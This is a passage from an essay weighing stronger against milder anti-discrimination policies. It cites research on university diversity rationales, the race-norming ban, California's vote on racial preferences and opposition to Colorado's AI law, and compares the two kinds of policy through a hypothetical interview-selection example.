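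Research on universities gives this objection some support. Many universities justify diversity by saying that it improves education, a rationale that the Supreme Court favoured for decades. *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes* (Starck, Sinclair and Shelton, 2021) found that white Americans preferred this rationale to a moral one, and that Black students fared worse relative to white students at universities that used it. *Support for Diversity and the Racial Status Quo* found that white Americans who relied more on such practical reasons held stronger attitudes in favour of the existing racial hierarchy. *Who counts as diverse?* links broad definitions of diversity to similar attitudes. These findings are correlations, and universities that use different rationales also differ in wealth, selectivity and other ways, so the rationale may not have caused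 the worse outcomes.

Defenders of milder policies reply that a policy helps nobody once voters or legislators have abolished it. Congress banned the Employment Service's scoring within racial groups, and Californians voted against bringing back racial preferences. The opposition in California included Latino as well as white voters. The Argument's *Can a liberal society do affirmative action right?* cites a poll in which 30% of Latino voters supported the measure and 41% opposed it.

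Milder policies can also face opposition. The US Chamber of Commerce kept objecting to Colorado's AI law after the state had removed the duty to prevent discrimination. The weaker a policy is, the longer it must last to do as much good. In the interview example, equal selection rates give B eight more interviews a year, while removing the internship points gives it four. Removing the points would therefore have to last more than twice as long to do more for B, and nobody seems to have measured whether milder policies last that much longer.
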